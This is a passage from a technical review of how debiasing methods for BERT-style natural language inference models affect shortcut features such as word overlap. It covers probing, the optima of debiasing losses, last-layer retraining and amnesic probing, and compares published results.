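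Without the two suspicious rows, the correlation between HANS accuracy and overlap compression across the remaining seven methods is about −0.1. This is a weak test because the seven HANS scores lie within three points of each other, but it gives no sign that the shortcut is more extractable under the better methods. The evidence for a rise in extractability is strongest for the losses that use a bias-only model. All of these probing results come from BERT. Korakakis and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a left-to-right model, but measured only its accuracy.

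## What the debiasing losses ask of a representation

Each of the four debiasing losses depends only on the main model's output probabilities, and a model can get those right whether or not its representation contains the shortcut. None of the losses pushes the shortcut out of the representation, so the rise in extractability is not surprising. In some settings, the losses even require the model to detect the shortcut.

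### Reweighting balances the labels

Suppose 100 training pairs have full word overlap, and 90 of them are entailments. The other 10 are neutral or contradictions, which we treat as a single label for simplicity. If the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 on all these pairs, reweighting gives each entailed pair a weight of 0.1 and each of the others 0.9. Both groups then have a total weight of 9 (90 × 0.1 and 10 × 0.9).

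The weighting also balances the labels for pairs without full overlap. If 30 out of 100 such pairs are entailments and the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.3, the entailments have a total weight of 30 × 0.7 = 21 and the other pairs have a total weight of 70 × 0.3 = 21. Overlap alone therefore no longer helps a final classifier predict the label in the weighted data.

But the encoder also gains nothing by dropping it. The final classifier scores each label $k$ with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation $z$, using a weight vector $w_k$. For an example with weight $a$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation is

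$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = a \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, w_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The differences $p_k - y_k$ sum to zero, so with three labels the gradient always lies in a plane. BERT-base's representation has 768 dimensions, which means that a training step pushes directly on two of them and leaves 766 alone. The other three losses change the weight or the probabilities in this formula, but the gradient stays in the plane. If the overlap feature lies outside it, the loss exerts no direct pressure to remove the feature, although updates to the encoder may still change it as a side effect.

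*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates two standards that are easy to confuse. A feature is uninformative if it doesn't help predict the label, and a prediction is invariant if it stays the same when the feature changes. Neither implies the other. Reweighting is meant to make the feature uninformative, but the claim that a model no longer uses a shortcut is about invariance.

### The optimum of product of experts

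Product of experts trains the combined probability $q_k = p_k b_k / \sum_j p_j b_j$. The average of $-\log q_y$ is lowest when $q_k$ equals the true probability $P(k \mid x)$ of the label given the whole input. The best main model therefore satisfies

$$p_k^{*} \;\propto\; \frac{P(k \mid x)}{b_k}$$

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives this optimum for product of experts and for a version of reweighting that divides each example's loss by $b_y$. With two labels, the usual weight of $1 - b_y$ leads to the same optimum.

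When the shortcut features $x^b$ and the rest of the input $x^{-b}$ are independent given the label, as Clark and colleagues assume, $P(k \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(k \mid x^{-b})\,P(k \mid x^b)/P(k)$. If the bias-only model is also accurate, $b_k$ equals $P(k \mid x^b)$ and cancels:

$$p_k^{*} \;\propto\; \frac{P(k \mid x^{-b})}{P(k)}$$

The main model's output no longer depends on the shortcut. As with reweighting, we can't infer anything about the representation from this result, which holds only if both conditions do.

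Some evidence suggests that word overlap violates the independence condition. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) trained RoBERTa-large, a later and bigger relative of BERT, only on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. They balanced the labels so that overlap couldn't predict them. The model still did badly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, especially entailments. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap pair may require only the knowledge that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require the knowledge that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place. If so, the features that signal entailment are not independent of overlap given the label.

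### When the bias-only model is overconfident

Suppose the bias-only model assigns entailment a probability of 0.99 on the overlapping pairs, where the true probability is 0.9. Its odds are then 99 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The combined prediction can be right only if the main model lowers the odds of entailment by a factor of 11 whenever the words overlap, so the main model has to detect the overlap.

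An overconfident bias-only model also errs in the opposite direction on the other pairs. If it gives entailment a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3, the main model has to raise the odds by a factor of nearly 4. Applying the same shift to every pair therefore can't correct both errors. An underconfident bias-only model creates a similar problem, because the main model has to supply the part of the shortcut that the bias-only model leaves out.

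The table gives the odds of entailment that the main model should learn from overlap alone when the true odds are 9 to 1. If the bias-only model assigns entailment a probability of $b$, the odds it should learn are $9\,((1-b)/b)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma = 1$ for both reweighting and product of experts.

| Loss | $b$ = 0.7 | $b$ = 0.9 (accurate) | $b$ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, product of experts | 3.9 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 11 |
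| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1,089 |

With focal loss at its usual setting of $\gamma = 2$, overlap becomes a sign of non-entailment even when the bias-only model is accurate. At $\gamma = 4$, the odds of entailment given overlap are 1 to 729. This fits Mendelson and Belinkov's finding that extractability rose with $\gamma$, though their bias-only model was a TinyBERT and may not have followed overlap this closely.

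Confidence regularization also makes overlap useful when the bias-only model is accurate. For example, suppose the teacher gives two entailed pairs the same probabilities, 0.98 for the correct label and 0.01 for each of the others. If the first pair has full overlap and the bias-only model gives entailment 0.9, its target for entailment is 0.44. If the second lacks full overlap and the bias-only model gives entailment 0.3, its target is 0.93. The main model can match both targets only if it can tell the pairs apart, and overlap distinguishes them. This might explain why Lyu and colleagues found the highest extractability with this loss, but not why Mendelson and Belinkov saw overlap become less extractable with it on SNLI.

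Experiments so far haven't tested these derivations. Mendelson and Belinkov probed representations, as did Lyu and colleagues, but neither group deliberately varied the bias-only model's confidence. Xiong and colleagues varied its confidence but measured only accuracy.

Their results do show that the problem is real. They calibrated bias-only models by adjusting the predicted probabilities to match how often each label actually occurs. The overlap model for MNLI was overconfident, with an average calibration error of 9.8 percentage points, which their better method reduced to 4.5. With product of experts, the main model's accuracy rose after calibration from 68.1% to 70.7% on HANS and from 82.8% to 84.1% on MNLI. The HANS gain is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.4 points across the uncalibrated runs, but the MNLI gain is much larger than the variation between runs.

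Xiong and colleagues also prove when debiasing should reduce accuracy on ordinary data. With two labels, the optimal debiased model rejects the more likely label exactly when the bias-only model gives that label a higher probability than the whole input justifies. For example, if the whole input makes entailment 95% likely and the bias-only model gives it 99%, the debiased model's odds of entailment are 19 to 99, so it answers "not entailed".

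### Signs of over-correction in behaviour

The closest behavioural evidence is the reversal in Clark and colleagues' artificial data, where the debiased model gave the label named by an unreliable token less than the neutral 33%. They also tried a variant called Learned-Mixin, which raises the bias-only probabilities to a power $g(x)$ that the main model computes from its own last hidden layer:

$$q_k \;\propto\; p_k\, b_k^{\,g(x)}$$

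The main model set $g$ to almost exactly 0 when the token was unreliable and to about 1.9 otherwise. The label named by the unreliable token then got 34.5%, so the reversal disappeared once the main model could switch off the bias-only model. But this required the hidden layer to carry information about when the shortcut was reliable.

On the word-overlap part of HANS, product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 49.0% to 81.3% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 96.3% to 53.7%. The average of the two fell from 72.7% to 67.5%. The share of pairs BERT labeled "entailment" fell from about 74% to about 36%, although half of them are entailments. The lower rate could be over-correction, but a model that ignored overlap might also answer "entailment" about a third of the time, since about a third of the MNLI training examples are entailments.

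### Other reasons why extractability might rise

Over-correction can't easily explain every result. Plain reweighting with an accurate bias-only model should make overlap uninformative, yet Lyu and colleagues found that reweighting made overlap more extractable. Their bias-only model may have been overconfident, or there may be another cause.

The heavily weighted examples may teach the model to recognise the shortcut. In the example above, a non-entailed pair such as "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" has nine times the weight of an entailed pair with the same overlap. To classify it correctly, a model that normally answers "entailment" has to learn what separates the exceptions from other overlapping pairs, which in this case is word order. A rule for such exceptions has to identify overlapping pairs first, so training on the exceptions could sharpen the overlap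 feature even if the bias-only model is perfectly calibrated.

Lyu and colleagues explain their own results differently, arguing that existing methods improve robustness by "adjusting the conditional probability of labels given biased features" without reducing those features in the representation. They think this is also why the methods lose accuracy on ordinary data. Their account matches the derivations above and explains why a shortcut would remain, but not why it would become easier to extract.

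Mendelson and Belinkov suggest that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait". Their negation probe detects only whether a negation word is present, but a model might also score higher on it as a by-product of better understanding what negation does to a sentence. Their tests of other linguistic properties can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because none of them measures how well a model handles negation.

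Joshi and colleagues develop a similar idea in more detail, arguing that a model learns *composite* features, which combine the shortcut with its context. For instance, a probe can detect "not" from a feature for "not good". If a debiased model relies more on these features, the shortcut stays extractable because it is part of them.

### Shortcuts that the task needs

Joshi and colleagues use two quantities from the study of causation to identify which shortcuts behave this way. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in examples that have both the feature and the label. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

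A film director's name in a review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, since replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change whether the review is positive. Negation in NLI scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. In one of their examples, the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" only because of the word "not". But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis doesn't always create a contradiction. They put word overlap in the same category. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and makes the label neutral.

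They tested the distinction on artificial sequences of ten symbols, where the shortcut was the presence of the symbol 2. In one task, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, so the shortcut was irrelevant. In the other, the presence of a 2 reversed the label, so the shortcut was necessary. As they weakened the correlation between the shortcut and the label in training, the irrelevant shortcut became harder to extract, but the necessary one remained easy to extract even when the correlation was zero.

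They also tried to remove shortcuts from RoBERTa-large with iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict a feature and deletes the direction it uses. By about 300 iterations, a linear probe had much more trouble detecting overlap, but accuracy on overlapping pairs that are not entailments had also dropped sharply. Removing an artificial shortcut, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, made little difference to accuracy. Deleting 300 directions removes much of a 1,024-dimensional vector and could damage unrelated features. The exclamation marks are a useful but imperfect control for such damage, because overlap may be spread over more directions.

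Necessity in this sense doesn't prove that the final representation has to contain the shortcut. An encoder has to read the word "not" to judge the differential pair correctly, but it could do this in an early layer and pass on only the fact that the sentences conflict. Removing negation from the input or the early layers would make such pairs impossible to solve, whereas removing it from the final representation would hurt accuracy only if the classifier still needed it or if the removal also deleted information about the label.

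### The accuracy cost of hiding a correlated feature

The last of these problems has a precise form. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, study a classifier whose predictions must be independent of an attribute such as gender. Let $Y$ be the label and $A$ the attribute, both with values 0 or 1, and let $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ be the error rates in the two groups defined by $A$. If the predictions are independent of $A$, then

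$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \bigl|\,P(Y=1 \mid A=0) - P(Y=1 \mid A=1)\,\bigr|$$

The proof uses the fact that a classifier whose predictions are independent of $A$ predicts label 1 at the same rate $r$ in both groups. In each group, the error rate is at least the distance between $r$ and the true rate of label 1. These two distances add up to at least the gap between the true rates, so the two error rates do too. The bound applies to any representation that hides $A$ completely, because every prediction made from it is independent of $A$. If the classifier predicts label 1 at different rates in the two groups, the bound falls by the difference between those rates.

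For overlap in MNLI, $Y$ is entailment. About 89% of pairs with full overlap are entailments, compared with about a third of pairs without it. If a model's answers are independent of overlap, its error rates on the two groups must therefore add up to at least 56 percentage points. The effect on overall accuracy can be much smaller. Mendelson and Belinkov's probing data contain 9,271 fully overlapping training pairs, about 2% of MNLI. If all the extra errors fell on pairs like these, overall accuracy would drop by a little over one percentage point.

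The bound applies only to test data in which the feature and the label are correlated. If they are independent, as in a balanced challenge set, the gap is zero and the theorem doesn't imply that removing the feature would lower accuracy. The theorem also doesn't rule out the weaker kind of removal, which allows the representation to keep the information about overlap that the label itself provides and is compatible with perfect accuracy.

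Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census data shows the trade-off, but also a loss of accuracy that the bound doesn't explain. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, together with an adversary, a second network that tries to recover gender from the representation. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much. A moderate adversary reduced the gap between predictions for men and women from 18.9 to 3.2 points and raised the summed error from 27.5% to 29.5%. Making the adversary ten times stronger narrowed the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the summed error to 36.0%, far more than the bound requires. *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates the achievable limits numerically, so that researchers can see how far a method falls short of them. A similar estimate for overlap or negation would show how much of the accuracy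 lost in debiasing is unavoidable.

### Telling the explanations apart

An irrelevant shortcut is a better test case than overlap or negation, because building it into a composite feature would not help the model. Joshi and colleagues made one by adding two exclamation marks to a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses; 90% of the marked hypotheses were labeled neutral. They then compared three debiasing methods, including subsampling, which discards examples until the shortcut and the label are unrelated. The table shows the compression of their probes on RoBERTa-large.

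| Method | Word overlap | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

Subsampling fits their account. It leaves overlap as extractable as before and makes the exclamation marks much harder to extract, though the probe still detects them with 97.7% accuracy. Product of experts and focal loss fit less well. Joshi and colleagues say all three methods break the correlation between shortcut and label, but product of experts lowers compression for the exclamation marks only slightly, and focal loss doesn't lower it at all. Composite features can't explain this. The main model may have needed to detect the marks to correct for the bias-only model, or the bias-only model may have missed part of the shortcut, so the main model kept using that part.

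Researchers could help separate these explanations by varying only the bias-only model's confidence and probing the main model at each level. If over-correction is the cause, the exclamation marks should be least extractable when that confidence is accurate and more extractable when it is too high or too low. The main model's use of the marks should also reverse direction between the two extremes. If the rise in overlap comes from composite features or from practice on hard examples, it should persist even when the confidence is accurate. Xiong and colleagues have already trained such a series for overlap, with nine levels of confidence, but they reported only the models' accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs.

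## Experiments that retrain only the classifier

Debiasing can change the encoder, the final classifier or both, and accuracy on a challenge set doesn't show which. Researchers can separate the two by freezing the encoder and replacing the final classifier with a new one trained on different data. Each sentence pair keeps the same representation, so any change in the predictions comes from the new classifier.

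An experiment can train a new classifier on the encoder from a standard fine-tuned model, using data where the shortcut fails, to test whether the encoder already contains the information a robust model needs. It can also train one on the encoder from a debiased model, using ordinary data where the shortcut helps predict the label, to test whether the classifier can still use the shortcut.

### How a new classifier can reverse a prediction

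Suppose a representation contains an overlap feature and a meaning feature. The meaning feature indicates the correct label 85% of the time, and among pairs with the same label, its errors don't depend on overlap. In the ordinary training data, 90 of every 100 pairs with full overlap are entailments, so a classifier trained on that data treats full overlap as giving 9 to 1 odds of entailment.

Suppose a pair has full overlap, but its meaning feature gives odds of 17 to 3 against entailment. Multiplying these by the odds from overlap gives 27 to 17 in favour, so the classifier wrongly answers "entailment". If a new classifier were trained on data where half of the fully overlapping pairs are entailments, it would give overlap odds of 1 to 1. Its answer would then depend only on the meaning feature and would change to "not entailed", even though the representation is the same.

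Some real networks combine features in roughly this way. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. The score their model gave a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Because the scores add, which is equivalent to multiplying odds, a new final layer can reduce the background's contribution without changing the bird's.

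### Standard encoders with a balanced classifier

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole model with standard fine-tuning. They then sort held-out examples into groups by label and shortcut, cut every group down to the size of the smallest, and fit a new linear classifier to the frozen representations. On MNLI the shortcut is a negation word, which gives six groups. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 613 held-out pairs, so a balanced set has only 3,678 pairs, compared with 206,175 for training the encoder. Because there are few examples for so many features, they penalize the size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They fit ten classifiers on different balanced subsets and average the weights.

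They also tested the method on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not, where the shortcut is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The table gives their results for BERT. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate.

| Method | MNLI: worst group | MNLI: average | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
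| Standard fine-tuning | 65.9% | 82.8% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| DFR | 74.7% | 82.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| JTT | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| GroupDRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

GroupDRO, which trains the whole network, raises accuracy on MNLI's worst group by 11.8 points. Retraining only the classifier raises it by 8.8 points, about three quarters as much. On CivilComments, retraining only the classifier improves worst-group accuracy slightly more than GroupDRO does, but it also lowers average accuracy more.

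The encoder apparently learned more useful features from the full, unbalanced training data than it could from a small balanced sample. Training all of BERT on only a balanced subset gives a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% on MNLI. The group sizes limit such a subset to at most 9,126 pairs.

These figures don't show exactly how much of GroupDRO's gain comes from the encoder and how much from the classifier. DFR fits its classifier to held-out examples that GroupDRO uses only for choosing settings, and the table doesn't include GroupDRO with a retrained classifier. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) made a fairer comparison. They took encoders from standard fine-tuning and from specialised group-robustness methods, and retrained the last layer of each on held-out data without the spurious correlation. On several image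 and language tasks, the ordinary encoders were "highly competitive" with the specialised ones. The model's architecture and pretraining also strongly affected the quality of the features.

Korakakis and colleagues cite this work for the broader claim that existing methods mainly improve the classification layer. The claim is plausible for GroupDRO, which barely changed how easily the shortcuts could be extracted. It is less plausible for product of experts and confidence regularization, which made the shortcuts easier to extract and could only have done so by changing the encoder.

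### Where the useful features come from

Successful retraining shows that the encoder contains the useful features, but they may have come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and fitted a new classifier for Waterbirds without fine-tuning the encoder. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the encoder first. A network fine-tuned without pretraining reached 53.9%. They don't give the same comparison for BERT, so it is unclear how much of the MNLI result depends on pretraining.

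In another control, a network learned only to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. A new classifier trained on its features could then tell a coat from a dress 92.1% of the time, so general visual features seem to be enough for that task.

Still, the image experiments show that a model's features can contain much more information than its behaviour shows. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to classify coloured digits, using training data in which each class had a fixed colour. Its worst-group accuracy was zero when the colours no longer matched. A new classifier, trained on the same frozen features but with balanced colours, raised that accuracy to 77.3%. The features contained enough information about the digits' shapes to classify most of them, but the original classifier had relied on the colours.

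### Conflicting results on inference data

In the experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, DFR gained about ten points on HANS, almost as much as GroupDRO, and lost only half a point on MNLI. Retraining only the classifier therefore produced nearly all of GroupDRO's gain. DFR also raised the score on a FEVER challenge set from 55.9% to 62.7%. Its largest gain, from 33.8% to 53.5%, was on a challenge set for detecting whether two questions mean the same thing. But it made almost no difference on a separate collection of stress tests for MNLI, where the score was 63.1% with DFR and 62.9% without it.

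The ten-point rise in average HANS accuracy means that the original encoder already separated many of the entailed pairs from the others, and that the old classifier used the difference poorly. Every HANS pair has full word overlap, so a feature for full overlap has the same value throughout the test set, and giving it less weight lowers every pair's entailment score by the same amount. If the encoder couldn't distinguish the entailed pairs from the others, this would improve accuracy on one half of HANS and reduce it equally on the other, leaving the average near 50%.

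Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) got very different results in *UNMASK*. Their system uses a language model to generate candidate surface patterns as short Python expressions, such as a test for negation words. It then selects patterns using statistical tests and edited sentences. For BERT on MNLI, they kept nine: three for word overlap, five for negation and absolute words such as "always", and one for long hypotheses. They used these patterns to form balanced groups without human labels.

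Retraining only BERT's classifier on these groups lowered its MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust. Of the six groups formed by label and negation, BERT did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word, where its accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. That group has only 87 pairs, but a fall from 54 correct answers to 33 is too large to dismiss. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy barely changed, from 71.3% to 70.9%. On CivilComments, the same method was the best of those tested for both models, raising worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa.

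| | Kirichenko and colleagues | Korakakis and colleagues | Ravuru and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples for the new classifier | Held-out data | Not stated | The encoder's own training data |
| Groups on MNLI | Label and negation | Not stated | Label and each of nine patterns, pooled |
| MNLI, worst group | 65.9% → 74.7% | – | 62.1% → 37.9% |
| HANS | – | 62.4% → 72.3% | 52.4% → 51.3% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 63.5% → 69.8% | 59.0% → 71.8% |

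The HANS figure of 51.3% comes from a version that Ravuru and Srivastava ran to follow the original DFR recipe more closely. All three studies used BERT-base, and their results agree on CivilComments. They differ most on MNLI's worst group, where Kirichenko and colleagues gained 8.8 points and Ravuru and Srivastava lost 24.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

Ravuru and Srivastava attribute their result to the task, arguing that shortcuts in inference are syntactic patterns spread over three labels, which a new classifier on a frozen encoder isn't expressive enough to reweight. In CivilComments, by contrast, mentions of identity are concentrated in the toxic class. This explanation can't be complete, because Kirichenko and colleagues used the same kind of linear classifier on the same three labels and it worked. A linear classifier also has separate weights for each label, so it would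 be too weak only if the encoder didn't represent the necessary distinctions linearly.

Reusing the training data is another possible cause of the 24-point loss on MNLI. The encoder has already fitted those examples, so their representations may make the task look easier than it is on new ones. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 92.9% with held-out data, 90.2% with training data and 74.9% with standard fine-tuning. On a task of predicting hair colour from photographs of faces, the figures were 88.3%, 80.7% and 46.9%. Retraining the classifier on reused data was therefore still much better than standard fine-tuning. Reuse also didn't prevent the gain on CivilComments in *UNMASK*. It may have reduced the benefit on MNLI, but it is unlikely to have caused the whole loss by itself.

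Ravuru and Srivastava's overlap patterns also don't single out pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The patterns cover pairs with more than two shared words, with more than half of their words in common, or with a high ratio of shared words to all words. Within a group that shares more than half its words, the labels can be balanced while the fully overlapping pairs are still mostly entailments. A new classifier would then still benefit from predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, which is the rule that HANS tests.

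Pooling the nine sets weakens the balance further, because the labels in each set are balanced for only one pattern. A set balanced for hypothesis length can still have more negation words among its contradictions than among its neutral pairs. In Kirichenko and colleagues' data, by contrast, negation does not predict the label.

One comparison in *UNMASK* suggests that the data were part of the problem. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained the whole model, including the encoder, on the same groups, the HANS score rose only from 52.4% to 56.8%. Product of experts, with a bias-only model built from the same patterns, reached 63.8%. The frozen encoder therefore can't be the only reason for the weak result on HANS. But training the whole model raised accuracy on MNLI's worst group to 68.6%, so freezing the encoder mattered more there.

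The encoders probably differed too. Before any retraining, Korakakis and colleagues' BERT scored ten points higher on HANS than Ravuru and Srivastava's. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as Kirichenko and colleagues, but used 1,024 examples per update instead of 16. At that size, five passes over MNLI's roughly 390,000 training pairs take fewer than 2,000 updates. Their warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, was 2,000 updates long. If both settings are as reported, the learning rate was still rising when training ended. The model still reached 84.6% on MNLI, but it may have learned fewer of the distinctions that HANS requires.

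Fitting the new classifier also seems to have gone wrong. In the version closer to the original recipe, BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% with three random seeds. Ravuru and Srivastava link the losses to the weight penalty, which reversed the sign of up to four coefficients related to their patterns. But the run with no reversals still lost about five points on MNLI and scored 50.9% on HANS. For the main results, they used a different penalty that they found more stable. They describe the fitting for those results as logistic regression with a standard solver in one place and as five epochs of gradient training in another, so it is unclear which they did.

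Differences in the data and the encoder are therefore more likely explanations than a general limit on what classifier retraining can do for inference tasks. To test this, researchers could use one encoder and vary only the retraining data, comparing held-out examples with reused ones, and groups based on full overlap with groups based on looser patterns. A quicker check would be to try every possible threshold for answering "entailment" on the original model's HANS scores. If no threshold gave much more than 50% accuracy, removing the overlap feature's influence from the classifier couldn't help either.

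Even if retraining the classifier clearly failed, the result would apply only to the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the final representation. They trained a classifier on selected features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A middle layer might therefore compute what the model needs to handle a misleading pair, even if retraining the final classifier can't recover it.

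### Debiased encoders with a biased classifier

The reverse experiment tests whether debiasing has made the shortcut unavailable. A researcher freezes the debiased encoder and trains a new classifier on ordinary data, where the shortcut helps. If the model follows the shortcut again, the encoder must still contain it or something closely correlated with it.

Research on gender bias gives a reason to run such tests. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) debiased models during fine-tuning on two tasks. They measured bias in the models' output and used description-length probes to measure how easily gender information could be extracted from the representations. The probes were a better indicator of debiasing than an adapted version of WEAT, a standard test of associations between word vectors. They also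 revealed cases of what the paper calls "superficial debiasing", where a lower bias score on the task is misleading about the model's internals.

The same test could be applied to inference shortcuts. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the debiased model from which overlap was easiest to extract got 74.0% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS right, compared with 38.9% for standard fine-tuning. Training a new classifier on ordinary MNLI, with the debiased encoder fixed, could show how much of this improvement comes from the encoder. If accuracy on those pairs fell to about 39%, most of the improvement would have come from the debiased classifier. If it stayed near 74%, the encoder would have learned something that protects even an ordinary classifier.

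Such a test needs two controls. The first is to retrain the standard model's classifier on the same data, which would show what retraining does by itself. The second is to retrain the debiased model's classifier with its original debiasing loss. This should restore the 74%, and if it doesn't, a fall under ordinary training would be hard to interpret. Comparisons should also use the same encoder before and after retraining, because the standard model's accuracy on these pairs varies so much between random seeds.

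Accuracy could stay high even if the encoder still contains the shortcut. In the two-feature example, suppose debiasing leaves overlap in place but raises the meaning feature's accuracy from 85% to 95%. A new classifier trained on ordinary data again treats overlap as odds of 9 to 1 for entailment, but the meaning feature now gives odds of 19 to 1 against. The combined odds are 19 to 9 against, so the model answers correctly. Using overlap still makes it less confident than it should be, but accuracy doesn't measure confidence. So although a return of the old errors is good evidence that the shortcut remained available, their absence is only weak evidence that it was gone.

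A return of the errors also wouldn't show that the debiased model used the shortcut before its classifier was replaced. The new classifier learned its weights from data where the shortcut helps predict the label, and the original one may have ignored it. The test measures the risk that the errors will return if someone later trains the model on ordinary data. To find out whether the model currently uses the shortcut, a researcher has to keep the existing classifier in place and change the feature.

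## Interventions that test whether the feature is still used

The main objection to probing is that a model can encode a property but ignore it when making predictions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training inference models on data where a property could not help with the task. Interventions address this objection by altering the feature, either in the representation or in the input sentences, and measuring how much the prediction changes.

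### Properties the task cannot use

Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to pick out the MNLI pairs whose premise and hypothesis both have a main verb in the past tense. Tense is constant across this training data, so it can't help a model tell entailment from contradiction. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. They trained the same models on each set and, for comparison, on ordinary MNLI samples of equal size. They then used a probe to predict tense, subject number or object number from the models' sentence vectors, on new sentences where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

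The four encoders were older than BERT. One added up word vectors, and the other three were versions of the LSTM, a recurrent network. For an LSTM that averaged its outputs, the probe detected tense with 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs alone. Across all four encoders and all three properties, making the property useless during training never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

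Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the same LSTM started from random word vectors and trained on all of MNLI, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. The control is also imperfect, because the parser's labels agree with the standard ones only about 88% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. Tense is not a shortcut, but the result still means that debiased models could ignore overlap when making predictions, even though Mendelson and Belinkov found high compression for it.

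### Erasing a feature from the representation

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a test of use that starts from a probe. They erase a property from the representation, pass the result to the rest of the model, and check whether the predictions get worse. The erasing method is iterative nullspace projection, which Joshi and colleagues also applied to RoBERTa:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the representations.
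2. Delete from every representation the component that this classifier reads. If the classifier has a single weight vector $w$, the new representation is $x' = x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$, so that $w^\top x' = 0$.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left and repeat, until the latest one is within a point of always guessing the most common value.

Deleting directions can damage a model regardless of what information they encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm as erasing the property, the test provides no evidence that the model used the property.

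They tested BERT on its original task of predicting words, using six grammatical properties. The table shows the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Probe accuracy was measured before the erasure, and the brackets give the score for always guessing the most common value.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Random directions deleted | Property erased |
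|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

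A linear probe detects phrase boundaries well above chance, yet erasing this information makes word prediction slightly better. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while deleting the same number of random directions lowers it by less than five. The test is nearly useless for grammatical relations because it deletes 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random does almost as much damage.

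Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (0.09, with a p-value of 0.87), but they tested only six properties, too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, because one clear case is enough to show that a property can be extractable without being used. But that case depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasing phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

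An unchanged prediction is also evidence only about the layers after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and pass on the result. Erasing overlap from an inference model's final representation wouldn't show whether an earlier layer had used it.

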